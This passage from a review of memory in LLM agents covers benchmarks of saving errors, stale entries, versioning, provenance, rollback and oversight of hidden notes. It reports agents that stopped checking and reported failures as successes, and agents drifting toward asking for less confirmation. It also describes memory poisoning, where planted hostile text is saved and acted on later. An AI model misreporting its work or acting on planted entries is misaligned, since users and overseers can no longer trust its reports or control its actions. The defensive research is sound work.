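The systems rarely made a wrong update, but Chen and colleagues warn against reading this as a success. In most cases the system had never saved the original fact, so it had nothing to update. The remaining questions, between 18 and 35%, went unanswered because the memory was missing.

Saving more also meant saving more errors. MemOS saved the most facts and the most traps, and Memobase the fewest of both. No system scored above 62% for accuracy across all its entries. Entries that matched the answer key were 86 to 92% accurate, so the low overall scores come mainly from entries that matched nothing in it. MemOS created 71,793 entries, nearly five times as many as the key contains.

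A second version of the test adds irrelevant dialogue until each user's history reaches a million tokens. The share of facts that Mem0 saved fell from 43% to 3%. MemOS saved 82% of the facts, but also 71% of the traps.

Six of the paper's nine authors work at MemTensor, the company that develops MemOS, which had the best overall results. Their claim that errors in saving carry over into answers relies mainly on indirect evidence, a loose tendency for systems that save more facts to answer better. In the longer test, Mem0 saved 3% of the facts and still answered 28% of the questions correctly. The figures for trapped remarks are stronger evidence because they measure false entries directly.

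### When a correct entry stops being true

An entry that was true when written can also become false later. In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) simulated an agent that must choose how to use its tools for each kind of task. A hidden setting determines which choice works, and after a stable period the setting reverses.

During the reversal, an agent with no memory succeeded 30.9% of the time. An agent with append-only memory, which keeps every entry in use, succeeded 21.0% of the time, so the memory hurt its performance. TEPA, the paper's own method, reached 95.0%. A version of the test on real files gave almost the same results, with 29.8%, 20.3% and 95.0%.

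Replacing the old entry with the newest one also scored 21.0%. In this test, that method saved only successes, so until the agent had a new success, the outdated entry stayed in use and kept pointing to a choice that no longer worked.

The paper gives a condition for when memory is worse than none. Suppose a search returns the outdated entry with probability $\xi$, the agent follows it with probability $\eta$, and entries that are still correct raise the success rate by $b$. Memory does net harm if

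$$\xi\,\eta > b$$

If a search returned the outdated entry 60% of the time and the agent followed it half of those times, the loss would be 30 percentage points. The correct entries would have to add more than that to make the memory worthwhile.

TEPA gives each entry a key, which says what it is about, and a value. It counts the later observations that support the value ($s$) and those that contradict it ($f$), and estimates the chance that the entry is still valid:

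$$q = \frac{s+1}{s+f+2}$$

The system retires an entry if $q$ falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. This rule is slow to retire an entry with a good history. After eight successes $q$ is 0.9, and it would take 21 failures to bring it below 0.3. A second rule therefore uses only recent outcomes. It retires the entry if there are at least three and fewer than 34% were successes, so two failures out of three are enough.

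Retired entries go into an archive, where a person can read them but ordinary searches don't find them. TEPA requires three supporting observations before a new value becomes eligible for use.

Simple programs with fixed behaviour made the choices in these simulations, so the size of the improvement is weak evidence of how much language models would benefit. The researchers also supplied the keys, so the system never had to work out whether two entries were about the same thing. In a separate test on stated facts, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered the questions, and TEPA did no better than keeping only the newest version of each fact. The results are good evidence that outdated entries need to be excluded from the search, but not that TEPA's rules are the best way to do it.

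*Experience Rot* (2026) found a similar problem with six language models. Agents used small artificial services whose interfaces changed without notice. Agents that had succeeded before stopped checking their results, and after the change they reported failures as successes. When the documentation was incomplete, they did worse than agents with no experience. Checking the stored result helped reliably, but required more calls to the model. Neither labelling entries with a version number nor pointing the agent to the documentation helped.

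### Keeping dated versions

If an update is wrong, overwriting the entry destroys the correct value. *MoM* (2026) proposes keeping one current value for each key, along with every value it replaced and the source of each. In its example, a user stated a personal best of 27:12 for five kilometres and later mentioned 25:50 in passing. An ordinary search for the user's personal best tends to return 27:12 because the earlier statement matches the question better. A system that keeps a current value returns 25:50 and can still restore 27:12 if the update was a mistake.

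MemStrata, the system in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026), marks outdated entries with an end date. When a statement has a clear subject, relation and value, software looks for an active entry with the same subject and relation. If the value differs, the software records an end date for the old entry, links it to the new one and makes the new one active. No model judges whether the two conflict. For text that doesn't fit this form, the system relies on similarity and a model's judgment.

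Returning only active entries seems to work much better than asking a model to reorder search results by date. In *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026), keyword search led to outdated answers 80% of the time. When a small model reordered the results by date, the rate fell to 38%, and the extra step typically took about 0.65 seconds. The rate fell to zero when software returned only active facts, although about 11% of those answers were wrong for other reasons.

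*StaleBench* (2026) reports that one deployed memory library no longer replaces old facts by default, although researchers cite this feature as the solution to outdated memories. Adding a simple layer that doesn't use a model raised the scores of two releases by 18.0 and 36.7 points.

The main drawback is that software can retire the wrong entry. In *Ground Truth First* (2026), a system filed a permanent allergy under a user's current state of health, and an entry about a passing cold then replaced it. The update rule worked correctly, but the system had misfiled the allergy. Zhao and Wu found that matching by an entry's address alone wrongly retired 47% of memories in a store with several facts about each subject.

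Showing a model the old versions of an entry can also make it less accurate. *Ground Truth First* tested a model on 81 questions about earlier values. The model answered 79 correctly when the current entry mentioned the old value in a sentence, but 72 when the versions appeared as separate dated records.

### Provenance and permission to write

Dates show when a value changed, but not whether there was good reason to believe it. According to *Agent Zero Memory* (2026), memory systems rarely record why a claim was accepted as true, and when a user corrects a fact, most either overwrite it silently or accumulate contradictions. In the paper's own design, each stored claim cites the conversation or file it came from.

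But an entry can link to the correct source and still be out of date. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026), an agent inherits a one-line memory based on a record from day 31. A newer record replaces that one on day 68, but the memory stays the same and still links to its original source. When the agent has to make a decision on day 79, it can discover the change only by following the link, and it can check a limited number of links.

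*EA-Graph* (2026) stores each claim about a program with the content that verified it, and withdraws the claim when that content changes. A claim that the tests passed would disappear after the next edit to the tested code. This method depends on software being able to detect the change, which it can do when a file is edited but not when a person changes jobs.

A stricter safeguard, used in *LEDGER* (2026), is to have the model propose claims and let fixed rules decide which ones the store accepts. The rules handle updates, conflicts and deletions, and developers or users can rank sources by reliability so that an agent's guess can't replace a value from a more trusted source. A fixed ranking can still reject a true correction, such as the nurse's report of a new warfarin dose. If a person reviews every uncertain case instead, the store falls behind.

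### Hostile text and the difficulty of undoing damage

Someone can also corrupt a store deliberately. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, explains that an agent may save hostile text during an ordinary interaction and act on it long after the attacker has gone. Filtering later prompts doesn't remove the text, because it is already in the store. The survey also describes how, without any attacker, routine interactions gradually make an agent less likely to ask for confirmation and widen the range of things it will do.

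In HaluMem's shorter test, the five systems with results saved between 19% and 55% of the trap remarks, although no user had confirmed them. The remarks weren't written as attacks, so these rates don't measure how often an attack would succeed. But systems that save unconfirmed text this readily have little protection against someone who plants it on purpose.

Separate write permission is the most direct defence, because it stops text from a web page or an email from becoming a trusted entry by itself. If a developer later learns that a source is hostile, provenance lets them find the entries that came from it. A developer can also test entries before using them. A variant of TEPA runs three trials to check whether a proposed entry helps where it should, avoids harm where it shouldn't apply and leaves unrelated tasks alone. At least two trials must succeed. This made updates to user preferences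 more reliable, but Zhou and colleagues designed it for mistaken entries, and an attacker could write an entry that passes.

Researchers have paid much less attention to repairing a store than to filling and searching it. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works by the stages of memory they deal with, and a work could count under several stages.

| Stage | Works |
|---|---|
| Retrieving entries | 269 |
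| Writing entries | 200 |
| Auditing how a system used them | 88 |
| Forgetting entries | 66 |
| Rolling back their effects | 27 |

None of the 435 works reports how often a system recovered after corruption, or what recovery required. The collection isn't exhaustive, and two people classifying the same works didn't always agree. But the search specifically targeted work on deletion, permissions and rollback, so the gap probably isn't exaggerated.

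Rolling back an entry is hard because it may already have influenced other entries and actions. If someone deletes an entry that an agent has already summarised, the summary can still contain the deleted information. The agent may also have sent an email or bought something because of the entry, and deleting the entry won't undo that. Ding and colleagues therefore want systems to keep a link from each action to the stored information that led to it.

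### Expiry and human review

Expiry limits how long an undetected error can last. For example, a system could stop using an entry after 30 days unless someone confirms it or a new observation supports it. But true entries expire too, and a suitable period depends on the kind of fact. A system in *Ground Truth First* sorted 161 facts by how changeable they were and put 75% of them in the expected class. When a fact is misclassified, automatic expiry could delete a lasting condition, such as an allergy, or keep a temporary one, such as a cold, for too long.

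People can correct errors that no rule anticipates if they can read the store and have time to do so. Plain text files are easy to read, but *Agent memory*, an overview from the Agentic AI Foundation, points out that they gradually collect old decisions, debugging notes, duplicates and speculation, which makes them harder to trust. The overview recommends keeping approved instructions and lasting information apart from temporary notes.

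This separation would also reduce the work of reviewing entries. In HaluMem's shorter test, MemOS created about 3,600 entries per user, more than two for every round of dialogue. Nobody will review all of them. A person could reasonably approve the few that affect money, health or what an agent may do, and let temporary notes expire.

### Memory that users can't see

In the Hangman experiment, private notes with a regular update step let models keep to one secret word. Other uses also need some privacy. A tutor shouldn't reveal the answer to its next exam question, and an agent negotiating a price shouldn't reveal its limit to the other side.

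Users can't correct an entry they can't see. If a private note wrongly records that a user approved a purchase, the agent may act on it in every session and give consistent answers about it. Consistency is useful when the note is right, but here it would make the error harder to notice.

The provider can still see notes that are hidden from users. Text notes pass through the provider's software, which can record every change in a log that the model can't edit. The log only helps if someone reads it or monitors it with software. Memories stored as vectors, such as Jeong's grid of numbers, are harder to check because people can't read the vectors or a log of changes to them.

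Monitoring an assistant's private notes could expose personal information that a user told only to the assistant. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, name privacy among the main concerns as agents move from fixed databases to memories they change themselves. Providers could reduce the exposure by having software scan the notes and show staff only the entries it flags.

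Many secrets also need to last only until a task ends. A Hangman host's software could show the notes after the game, and a hash would let the player check that the word never changed. At the start, the software would add a long random string to the word and publish a hash of the result. At the end, it would reveal the word and the string so the player could recompute the hash. The random string stops the player from finding the word early by hashing every word in a dictionary. However, the hash covers only the word. If an agent has access to someone's email or money, the rest of its notes still need monitoring while it works, because reading them afterwards may be too late.
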